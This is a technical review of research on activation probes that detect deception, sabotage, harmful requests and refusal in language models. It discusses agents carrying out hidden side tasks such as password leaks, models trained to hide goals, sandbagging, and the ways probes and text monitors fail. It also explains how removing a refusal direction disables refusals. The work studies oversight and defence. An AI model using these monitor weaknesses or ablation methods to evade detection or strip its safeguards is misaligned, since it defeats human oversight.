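Most of the data come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. For example, a MASK conversation might continue with "Did you answer accurately?", and the model answers "Yes" or "No". The final answer determines the label, so a false reply followed by an honest admission counts as honest. A probe trained on these examples can't succeed just by detecting that a conversation contains a lie, a shortcut the Apollo probe may have used.

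The tests use agents, models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools. In SHADE-Arena, the agent does office-style work such as handling payments, and in BashArena it administers a computer system. In half of the SHADE-Arena runs and four-fifths of the BashArena runs, the agent also has a hidden side task, such as leaking passwords. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues ask the agent whether it has done anything it shouldn't and score its activations twice, once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No". They subtract one score from the other, which cancels any shift that affects both answers equally, such as the 4-point rise in the first section's example.

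A judge model marks the first step toward the side task. That step and all later ones count as positives, and earlier steps and honest runs count as negatives. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best AUROC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions.

The text monitors don't see the agent's instructions, which contain the side task. This could give the probes an advantage, but it can't explain the whole result. Steps before the first act of sabotage count as negatives, so a detector that recognised only the presence of a side task would have an AUROC of about 0.83 on SHADE-Arena and 0.73 on BashArena. It could do better if its score also rose over the course of a run.

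### How well the agent results hold up

The probes' recall at a 1% false-positive rate varies much more than their AUROC. The table gives this recall on SHADE-Arena for the best of four probe designs and for EFC, one of two designs Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend. EFC combines activations from six layers and scores their averages and covariances across tokens.

| Agent | Best probe | EFC |
| --- | --- | --- |
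| Qwen3.5-2B | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 23.2% | 3.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 29.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The more complex designs are not always better. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the best probe is the linear one, which averages the outputs of separate linear probes on six layers. On examples from the same 28 families as the training data, the linear probes for Qwen3.5-397B averaged an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.997 for EFC. On SHADE-Arena, the four designs were within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. Much of the advantage on familiar data therefore did not carry over.

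The thresholds behind these recall figures come from the negative steps of the test runs. Every agent has more than 7,000 such steps, so chance variation is a minor concern. The larger problem is that an operator would have to set the threshold on other data. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this, the false-positive rate was well above its target.

The rate is also per step, while an operator may have to investigate whole runs. Honest SHADE-Arena runs by Qwen3.5-397B average about 31 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 27% of honest runs would have at least one. For BashArena, where honest runs average about 78 steps, 54% would. False alarms probably cluster within runs, which would lower these percentages.

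Hollinsworth and colleagues also chose the follow-up question after seeing test results. On SHADE-Arena they asked "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" That question caused too many false alarms on BashArena, so there they asked about actions "towards a hidden side task", which describes exactly what the test contains. The more specific question raised AUROC on Qwen3.5-397B by 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the probe design. Without it, the best probe would have scored about 0.95 or lower on BashArena, behind the strongest text monitor's 0.976. The SHADE-Arena comparison doesn't have this problem, since most probes would have scored slightly higher there with the more specific question.

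Claude Opus 5.5, one of the text monitors, refused to score about half of the sabotage steps on Qwen3.5-397B, and the researchers counted each refusal as maximum suspicion. Some other monitors gave the maximum score to so many honest steps that no threshold could keep false alarms below 1%. But on Kimi K3, the text monitor GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the SHADE-Arena sabotage steps at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly more than the best probe. The paper's conclusion that probes outperformed every text monitor is therefore a little too strong, although the probes cost far less to run.

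The choice of scenarios may also have made the test easier. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 14 of SHADE-Arena's 26 scenarios and left out the rest mainly because the sabotage in them was hard to label step by step. They computed confidence intervals by resampling runs, so the intervals apply to further runs of the same 14 scenarios, not to new ones.

Transcript format also affects probe performance, at least on small models. Only 5.5% of the FIBS examples contain written-out reasoning. When the researchers kept the agent's earlier reasoning in the transcript, AUROC fell by 0.13–0.17 on Nemotron-3 Nano, to 0.47–0.60, but changed by less than 0.02 on Nemotron-3 Ultra.

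### More rows or more families

A main finding of the FIBS study is that performance improves with more training data. In the main experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the number of examples from 3,000 to 152,980 but always drew from all 28 families, in equal numbers except in the full set. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of adding more examples of familiar kinds. On Qwen3.5-397B, going from 39,000 examples to the full set raised AUROC by 0.003 to 0.010, depending on the probe.

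A separate experiment varied the number of families while keeping the number of examples fixed. It trained 640 probes on one to 28 families, chosen in random order, and scored them on SHADE-Arena. With 39,000 examples, going from 14 to 28 families changed average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 6,000 examples, using more than one family raised AUROC by 0.016 to 0.049 in the cases where the gain was statistically clear.

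This result is surprising because the study attributes its success partly to diversity. If a probe trained on a single family comes within about 0.05 of one trained on many, breadth contributes little to success on SHADE-Arena. The result also agrees with Hopkins and colleagues' finding that combining datasets did not help. The experiment scores every probe on SHADE-Arena, not on the families left out of that probe's training, so it doesn't measure transfer between families. A probe trained on one family could do well on SHADE-Arena and still fail on several of the other 27.

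### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design, so no single comparison can explain the gap.

| | Hopkins and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector | Fine-tuned model that answers a question | Probe on the activations of an unchanged model |
| Largest model behind the main result | Gemma 3, 27B | Qwen3.5, 397B |
| Training examples | About 5,000 per run | 152,980 |
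| Meaning of a lie | Contradicts a belief stated in another context | Contradicts something in the transcript |
| Label errors | Judge changed about 25% | Estimated at 0.74% |
| Unseen test | The other half of the lie types | Agents with hidden side tasks |
| AUROC on the unseen test | 0.70–0.75 | 0.987 and 0.980 |

A more capable model is probably a large part of the explanation. The number of parameters is not the reason, because FIBS probes caught 74.7% of sabotage steps on Qwen3.5-27B, which is the same size as the largest Gemma 3 model, and did no better on the 397B model. Models of equal size can differ greatly in ability. Cooney and colleagues list general capability index scores of 42 for Qwen3.5-27B and 10 for Gemma 3 27B. In their tests on more than 30 models, all four types of lie detector were more accurate on models with higher scores. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B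 could identify lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked, with no training.

The type of detector may contribute, but neither study tested both types on the same data. Fine-tuning changes the model that has to answer, and might teach it to recognise the training settings at the expense of more general abilities. A probe leaves the model unchanged, but the results on Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B show that this doesn't guarantee transfer.

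Both studies used a follow-up question, so that can't be the whole explanation either. The difference is in which statement the probe had to judge. When an agent leaks a password and the researchers fill in "No" as its answer to a question about side tasks, that answer is the lie, and it falsely denies something that just happened in the transcript. Most of the FIBS training families contain false denials of the same form, so the probe was trained on this way of lying, though not on password theft. Hopkins and colleagues also ended every transcript with a question, but their detectors had to judge whether an earlier answer was a lie, which often depended on what the model had said in a different conversation.

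If this explanation is right, FIBS probes should do worse when the transcript doesn't reveal the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran several such tests, including one on models trained to hide a goal, and the probes mostly did well. In one test, they took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten and added a hint pointing to either that answer or a different one. The probes had to tell whether the model still gave the answer it believed. One of the complex designs scored close to 1 on the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, but so did a method that needs no probe and uses the model's own probabilities for admitting or denying that the hint had changed its answer. The test may also be easier than it looks, because answers that a capable model gives ten times out of ten are usually correct, so a probe for wrong answers would do well.

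Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often give false answers. All four probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The researchers kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly truthful or maximally deceptive, which removed the hard cases. They also didn't match true and false answers to the same question, so a probe could raise its score by recognising which questions tend to draw false answers. Comparing true and false answers within each question would remove that advantage, but testing on held-out questions wouldn't, because the probe never trained on any of these questions.

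## Controlled experiments on what probes learn instead

A new dataset usually differs from the training data in subject, length, layout and author, so when a probe fails on it, researchers can't tell which difference is responsible. Some researchers have therefore changed one thing at a time, for example by replacing the harmful words in a request and keeping the rest of the sentence.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

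In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate one set of harmful requests from one set of ordinary instructions, and was over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two sets. The researchers then tested the probes on two unseen sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and one unseen set of ordinary instructions, Dolly. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged as harmful in each set.

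| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

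Each test set contains a single class, so these figures are recall and false-alarm rates at one threshold, and they show almost nothing about how the probes rank harmful prompts against harmless ones. If every HarmBench prompt is paired with every Dolly prompt, the last probe in the table puts only the harmful prompt above the threshold in 0.5% of pairs and only the harmless one in 5.4%. In the remaining 94%, both prompts are on the same side of the threshold and either could score higher, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.005 to 0.946.

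A higher threshold wouldn't help, because raising it can't increase recall. At any false-alarm rate up to 5.4% on Dolly, this probe catches at most 0.5% of HarmBench. Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. A probe that generally scored HarmBench higher than Dolly would be unlikely to do that, so a badly placed threshold is probably not the only problem.

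To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained classifiers that only count words and short phrases. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar datasets, and mostly above 95%. The probes' 98% is therefore weak evidence that they detect anything beyond vocabulary. But two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the word counters on HarmBench, AdvBench or Dolly, where the comparison would have been more informative.

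The next experiment is more direct. GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to change their phrasing, and the share flagged fell to 17% or less. For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, the percentages flagged were:

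| | Original phrasing | Paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful content | 99.5 | Not tested |
| Harmless content | 79.4 | 4.0 |

Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that familiar phrasing alone is often enough to trigger the probe, but harmful content may still affect the score. They conclude that probes learn superficial patterns rather than harmfulness, but they did not test harmful requests in new phrasing, which could show this. Suppose a probe adds 3 points for familiar phrasing and 2 for harmful content, and flags any score above 2.5. The original requests score 5, their harmless rewrites 3 and the paraphrases of those rewrites 0, so the probe flags the same groups as in the experiment. It misses a harmful request in new phrasing, which scores only 2, and this would also explain the misses on HarmBench. Yet within each phrasing, it scores every harmful request above every harmless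 one. Comparing each original request's score with that of its harmless rewrite would help to establish whether content affects the score.

Some of the rewrites are also odd enough that a model might reasonably interpret them as misspelled or disguised harmful requests. GPT-4o was told to use substitutes that resemble the original words, and its instructions gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money".

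The probes also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words harmlessly, as in "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to these words. But many of the prompts are also short how-to questions, so the phrasing may have contributed. Testing the probes on similar questions without alarming words would separate the two explanations.

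Changing the probe made little difference. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewrites, and probes on early, middle and late layers all did badly on AdvBench. When the researchers asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on AdvBench and HarmBench and almost perfect on the harmless sets. These models can evidently recognise harmful requests, at least when asked. The probes read activations produced without such a question, and the Did-You-Lie results suggest that adding one can help a good deal.

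### The wording of the prompts

Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the contrasting instructions used to train a deception probe explained most of the variation in AUROC. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied the effect of wording on probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The usual probe is the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and used all 36 pairings with identical tasks. Two directions built from the same pair of framings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

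The framing could also reverse the conclusion about whether probe scores for evaluation awareness rise or fall with model size, on which two earlier studies disagreed. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël found correlations between score and size ranging from −0.99 to +0.94, positive for 21 of the 36 pairs of framings and negative for the other 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families, one with six sizes and one with four.

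More test items would not fix this, for much the same reason that more prompts from the same ten datasets barely raise the effective sample size. Current studies typically use one pair of framings, but Noël estimates that comparing models reliably takes about nine if the models differ as much as the published scores imply.

Implementation details that papers often leave out can also have a large effect. Noël wrote 12 implementations that fit the same published description but differed in details such as which layers they compared and which tokens they dropped before averaging. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other factor, while the model accounted for less than 1%. Averaging is especially a concern when response formats differ, because an average over a whole reply includes its layout and explanations as well as its answer. A change of format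 can therefore affect a probe that uses this average differently from one that reads only the last few tokens.

The training prompts can also leave it unclear what a probe measures. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

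Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A probe fitted to conversations with allies had a truth AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the true bit was still decodable, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which the operator of a real monitor may not have. It may also have read a retained copy of the bit, since the prompt states it.

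Refitting can create apparent differences between prompts as well. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and fitted a new probe to the ally conversations under each one. The new probes' AUROCs for truth on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe fitted under another prompt and then left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one of the prompts, the refitted and unchanged probes were both 100% accurate on new ally conversations, so an ordinary test set could not have shown which one to use. On the same rival conversations, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the unchanged probe 0.986.

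The same ambiguity affects probes trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, such as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. In one of Jayabahu's checks, the response after the instruction didn't state the bit, so there was no lie to detect, but probes could still tell the two instructions apart. A high AUROC on such pairs can therefore come from recognising the instruction.

More varied training text can remove some of this dependence on wording. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed, and probes on larger models tended to do worse. After Kumar added four of the eight test styles to the training data, average AUROC on the other four was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The activations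 therefore still contained enough information to separate the classes, and the collapse came mostly from narrow training data.

However, a new style is a much smaller change than a new kind of lie. Kumar's probes also transferred poorly between deception datasets, and a separate analysis indicated that a poor choice of layer was not the cause. When Cooney and colleagues gave the Apollo probe more varied training data, it did slightly worse on average. Adding variety seems to help most when the training data vary in the same way as the test data.

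### Who wrote the text

A detector can also learn to recognise which model wrote a text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that classifies embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) rather than the model's activations. It caught 89% of the sandbagging in an evaluation that mixed text from different models, but only 2% (95% confidence interval 0% to 8%) when comparing texts from the same model. The same kind of detector could also separate one model's honest answers from another's.

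Lin and colleagues found a related problem when a trusted model reads the answers to detect sandbagging. Its suspicion ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, so it tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious. Honest mistakes also produce wrong answers, so a fair test needs to include them. A third method, which checks whether a model behaves consistently across contexts, caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false-positive rate.

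An activation probe can have the same problem if one model wrote the honest examples in its training data and another wrote the deceptive ones. Many training sets are at least partly off-policy, meaning that people or other models wrote the text that the monitored model reads. Models seldom misbehave spontaneously, so off-policy examples are much easier to collect. But a probe trained on them might also learn to detect when the model is reading a lie, which may look different internally from telling one.

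Hopkins and colleagues tested whether training on on-policy lies would solve the transfer problem and found that it did not. By contrast, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did well on on-policy agent runs after training on text written mostly by other models. Qwen3.5-122B wrote about 3% of the training examples and the 27B and 397B versions wrote none, yet the best probes caught about the same share of sabotage steps on all three models. On-policy training data are therefore not sufficient for transfer, and not always necessary. Neither study trained the same detector on matched on-policy and off-policy examples, so they can't show how much training on off-policy text reduces accuracy.

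Off-policy data need some care. For the FIBS families that contain on-policy lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues also generated off-policy examples, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut. They balanced the labels exactly and controlled for transcript length and number of messages. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) trained probes on transcripts from a Llama 8B model prompted to sandbag. It used honest and sandbagging prompts of the same length so that the probe couldn't use token position as a cue. However, the paper notes that the 8B model is weaker than the models under test, so even its best answers may look like underperformance by their standards.

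### Four controls

The easiest control to run is a text-only baseline, a classifier that sees the words but not the activations. On the 400 items that Noël used to score evaluation awareness, a word-counting classifier had an AUROC of 0.993. The testing items were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment items were real user requests, so words such as "choice" revealed the label. A standard set of harmful and harmless instructions, which Noël used for refusal, was just as easy to classify from its words, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.799. A high probe score on either set is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects more than surface features of the text. These results don't show that words beat activations, because the word classifier had trained on labelled items of the same kind and the probe directions had not.

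A probe can also outperform a text-only baseline. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared an attention probe with a word-statistics classifier trained on the same synthetic data, and the classifier did significantly worse on the separate evaluation datasets. A claim about transfer requires testing the baseline on the same held-out groups as the probe, as *How High Is 0.6?* does.

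Permuted labels, the basis of the control task that Belinkov reviews, are a weaker control than researchers sometimes assume. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the gap in accuracy between real and random labels selectivity, and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about probes that predict whether a model's medical answers are correct. Their AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with real labels, but averaged 0.488 over all layers when the training labels were shuffled. The paper infers that the probes detect correctness rather than spurious structure.

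That doesn't follow, because shuffling the labels breaks the link between the label and every feature, including shortcuts. The earlier example of ten datasets with distinctive layouts makes this clear. A classifier that recognises only the layouts would have these accuracies on a random split:

| Labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Real | 100% |
| Shuffled among individual prompts | About 50% |
| Shuffled among whole datasets | 100% |

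A probe that only recognises datasets can have a selectivity of 50 points under the usual shuffle of labels among individual prompts, even though it has not learned to detect attacks. That shuffle detects memorisation and some errors in the test procedure. To detect a dataset shortcut, the researcher has to give every prompt in a dataset the same random label. If the probe does as well on these labels as on the real ones, it may have been recognising datasets.

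The control should also go through the same selection steps as the probe. In the medical study, choosing the best layer for each model raised the average shuffled AUROC to between 0.54 and 0.58, depending on the style of the text, with a maximum of 0.62. Noël also uses the best layer and counts an inverted ranking as a success, so even a meaningless direction scores above chance. Noël measured this effect by randomly reversing some of the contrasts between pairs of prompts from an earlier study before averaging them. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, depending on the model and prompt format.

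Across 11 combinations of model and concept, covering evaluation awareness and refusal, only three real directions beat the permuted-label control by two standard deviations. The other eight may still contain information. On refusal, AUROC was already close to 1, so the real directions had little room to beat the control. Distinguishing them from the control would require harder test sets.

Matched pairs avoid some of these problems by making the positive and negative examples nearly identical. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes six such datasets, each with up to a million examples, in which the two members of a pair share every word except those that decide the label. The researchers also tracked words that kept appearing with only one label and used them with the other label in later pairs, so that a probe couldn't rely on a word such as "never" to predict the label. For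 jailbreaks and prompt injections, they placed a harmful or a harmless request inside the same kind of attack, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the attack's format. This is close to the comparison needed in light of the rewritten requests in *False Sense of Security*.

Hollinsworth and colleagues went further by using pairs of transcripts with the same text. They compared two models, only one of which had been trained to pursue a particular hidden goal. Both models denied having the goal, but only the trained model was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, no text-only classifier could have told the transcripts apart, but the best probe had an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on familiar data, it detected 94% of the lies with a 3% false-positive rate.

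This design matches the text across two models, so the probes could in principle have relied on a difference between the models that is unrelated to lying. A second test kept the model fixed and compared transcripts about its real hidden goal with transcripts about other goals, and the probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.997. The wording of the goals could have helped the probes in this test but not in the first, so the two results together are much harder to explain by a shortcut than either is alone.

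Testing whether a probe can handle new phrasing requires holding out whole templates. Matched pairs alone aren't enough, because a researcher can build a million of them from a few templates. In a harder version of Jayabahu's game, the model had to work out the secret bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on two of the four templates had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards. However, all four templates required the same comparison, so the test covered new wording but not a new kind of inference.

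## Refusal probes, held-out categories and intervention tests

Matched pairs and text-only baselines help show what a probe responds to, but they can't show whether the model uses the same information. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Refusal suits such experiments because stock phrases such as "I cannot" make it easy to recognise.

### Computing and testing a refusal direction

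The usual method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. This gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and formatting token after the instruction. They kept the candidate that most effectively changed whether the model refused while otherwise changing its behaviour as little as possible, whereas a researcher building a probe would keep the one that best separates harmful from harmless instructions.

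They tested directions with two interventions. The first adds the direction to an activation h, and the second removes whatever part of h lies along it:

Adding: h′ = h + αr

Removing: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1

The number α sets how strongly the direction is added, and Arditi and colleagues used α = 1. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful ones. They concluded that a single direction mediates refusal.

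However, r is the difference between harmful and harmless requests, not between refused and accepted ones. In the training data, nearly all harmful requests are refused and nearly all harmless ones are accepted, so only the interventions justify calling r a refusal direction.

### Different reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as lacking an ability or enough information to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories. Six involve safety or content policy, two involve requests beyond the model's abilities, two involve incomplete or unanswerable requests, and one involves harmless requests that sound harmful.

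Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95, so noise can't explain the differences between categories.

Yet all but one of these directions had much the same effect when added. The test set contained 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and the unmodified models refused half of each group. On all three models, every direction except the one for incomplete requests raised refusals to at least 88% of the harmful prompts and 85% of the harmless ones. The incomplete-request direction worked on Gemma-2-9B, worked less well on Llama-3-8B, and barely changed Qwen-7B's refusal rates.

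These figures come from interventions strong enough to make the models refuse almost everything, where all effective directions look alike. Weaker interventions are more informative. Joad and colleagues report that these show the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests, though refusals rise slightly more slowly for the categories unrelated to safety.

The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made Gemma cite its own limitations in all 25 test responses, while most of the safety directions made it cite harm or ethics almost every time. The contrast was weaker on the other two models. On Llama, for example, nine of the 11 directions mostly produced safety refusals.

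*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) isolated this effect by starting from requests that Gemma-2-9B already refused, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. Adding the direction for harmful content raised the rate of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the requests, but it now gave harm as the reason. Adding the system-prompt direction to harmful requests had a much smaller effect.

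That study used only ten prompts per category to fit its directions and ten to test this effect. With so few examples in a space of 3,584 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any two categories perfectly. Khindkar and Povarova point this out and do not claim that their classifiers generalise.

Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that the model stopped refusing in Joad and colleagues' experiment.

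| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of the 11 category directions | 6.5 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Most effective category direction | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| One direction from all 11 categories mixed | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Joad and colleagues infer a shared core of refusal from the success of the mixed direction, but they computed that direction from every category in the test. Ying and colleagues' all-domain truth probe has the same weakness. A fairer test would build the mixed direction from ten categories and remove it on prompts from the eleventh.

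Simple geometry suggests that much of the effect would remain if the tested category were left out of the average. If every pair of category directions had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the average of all 11 would have a similarity of 0.74 with each of them, and an average of ten would have a similarity of 0.67 with the one left out. This is only a guess, because cosine similarity has predicted transfer poorly elsewhere.

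### Using a refusal probe to detect harm

The difference between harmfulness and refusal matters most when a jailbreak works. A perfect refusal probe would flag no successful jailbreaks, because the model doesn't refuse them. It would flag harmless requests that the model refuses, including questions the model declines only because it lacks the information to answer.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks move the activations after the prompt's formatting tokens away from the refusal cluster, while those at the end of the user's instruction often stay close to the harmful cluster. They built a detector from the activations at the end of the instruction. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, the detector identified 75% of harmful prompts for Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 identified 17.8%. Those figures are recall, so a fair comparison also needs the two detectors' false-alarm rates.

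They also intervened on each direction to test whether harmfulness and refusal are separate. Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. They therefore appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and asked for the answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

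A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post about the work objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The authors replied that the refusal direction may simply promote words associated with refusal, in which case it could push the model towards "No" and hide any change in its judgement of harm. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem.

Other experiments separate harmfulness from refusal. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, computed harmfulness directions for 11 categories from closely matched pairs of requests, then subtracted the part of each that lay along a general harmfulness direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the remainder of the hate and harassment direction raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made the model refuse only 1% of them. Adding the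 remainder of the illegal-activity direction raised the share judged harmful by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1% of the requests.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly changed its score on moral judgements. Replacing parts of the model's activations with those from matched requests indicated that refusal depended on a narrow harm signal, not on the wider moral information the model used for its judgements. The full replacement test covered one model and 42 pairs of requests, and a smaller check on Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result.

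A probe presented as a harmfulness detector needs testing on harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. Ordinary test sets contain few of either.

### What these studies hold out

Most of this work compares directions or tests interventions. The table shows how far each study goes towards testing prediction on new groups.

| Study | What is new in the test | Predicts refusal in an unseen category? |
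| --- | --- | --- |
| Arditi and colleagues | Harmful requests from another dataset, for interventions | No |
| Joad and colleagues | Other categories, when adding or removing one category's direction | No |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Another category, when adding a direction | No |
| Park and colleagues | Harmless requests, for interventions | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Kinds of jailbreak, for predicting harmfulness | No |

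Three further studies come closer to testing prediction, but none settles the question. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) intervened on autoencoder features found in one category of harm and measured the effect on others. Features common to all seven categories affected refusal far more than features specific to one. This experiment tests whether interventions transfer, and the common features were chosen using every category, including the one being tested. They also report that refusal features help probes classify unfamiliar adversarial prompts, which is evidence about new prompt families rather than new categories of harm.

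*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a probe that sorts harmful prompts into ten categories, with AUROCs from 0.889 to 0.972 on 982 held-out prompts. All ten categories appear in the training data, and the probe predicts the kind of harm, not whether the model will refuse. The average AUROC was already 0.903 at the first layer, so the prompts' vocabulary may account for much of the result.

*Refusal Before Decoding* (2026), which trains probes to predict whether a model will refuse a request, comes closest to a group-level holdout. The researchers had a language model rewrite each refusable request in the style of an acceptable one, and vice versa, to make style a less useful shortcut. They grouped similar prompts into clusters before dividing the data into training and test sets. This keeps near-copies of training prompts out of the test set, but a cluster is usually narrower than a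 category, so the training set could include requests about credit-card fraud while the test set includes requests about insurance fraud.

There is therefore little direct evidence on how well refusal probes predict across held-out categories. Fomin's test on whole attack categories is relevant, but it measures detection of malicious prompts, regardless of how the model responds to them.

Joad and colleagues' 11 categories would be a good starting point for the missing experiment. A researcher could train a probe on ten categories and predict refusals in the eleventh, repeating this until each category had been held out. Harmful and harmless requests would be scored separately so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting harm, and each category would need enough accepted and refused requests of both kinds. Even if the probe passed on all 11, its failure rate on new categories could still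 be as high as 24% by the earlier formula.

### Control without prediction

Some researchers consider intervention stronger evidence than correlation. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests in encoded form, says its own probe falls short of this standard because the evidence for it is only correlational. The probe would have passed a permutation test on 14 encodings, but the paper claims success on only two, after a stricter comparison with text that can't be decoded.

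A direction can control refusal without predicting it, so intervention would not have solved that problem. Suppose a model's activations have two entries, one that responds to violent requests and one to fraud. The model refuses whenever their sum is at least 1. A researcher with only violent and harmless examples would find the direction (1, 0).

| Request | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Normally | After adding (1, 0) | After removing (1, 0) |
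| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent | (1, 0) | 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Fraudulent | (0, 1) | 0 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

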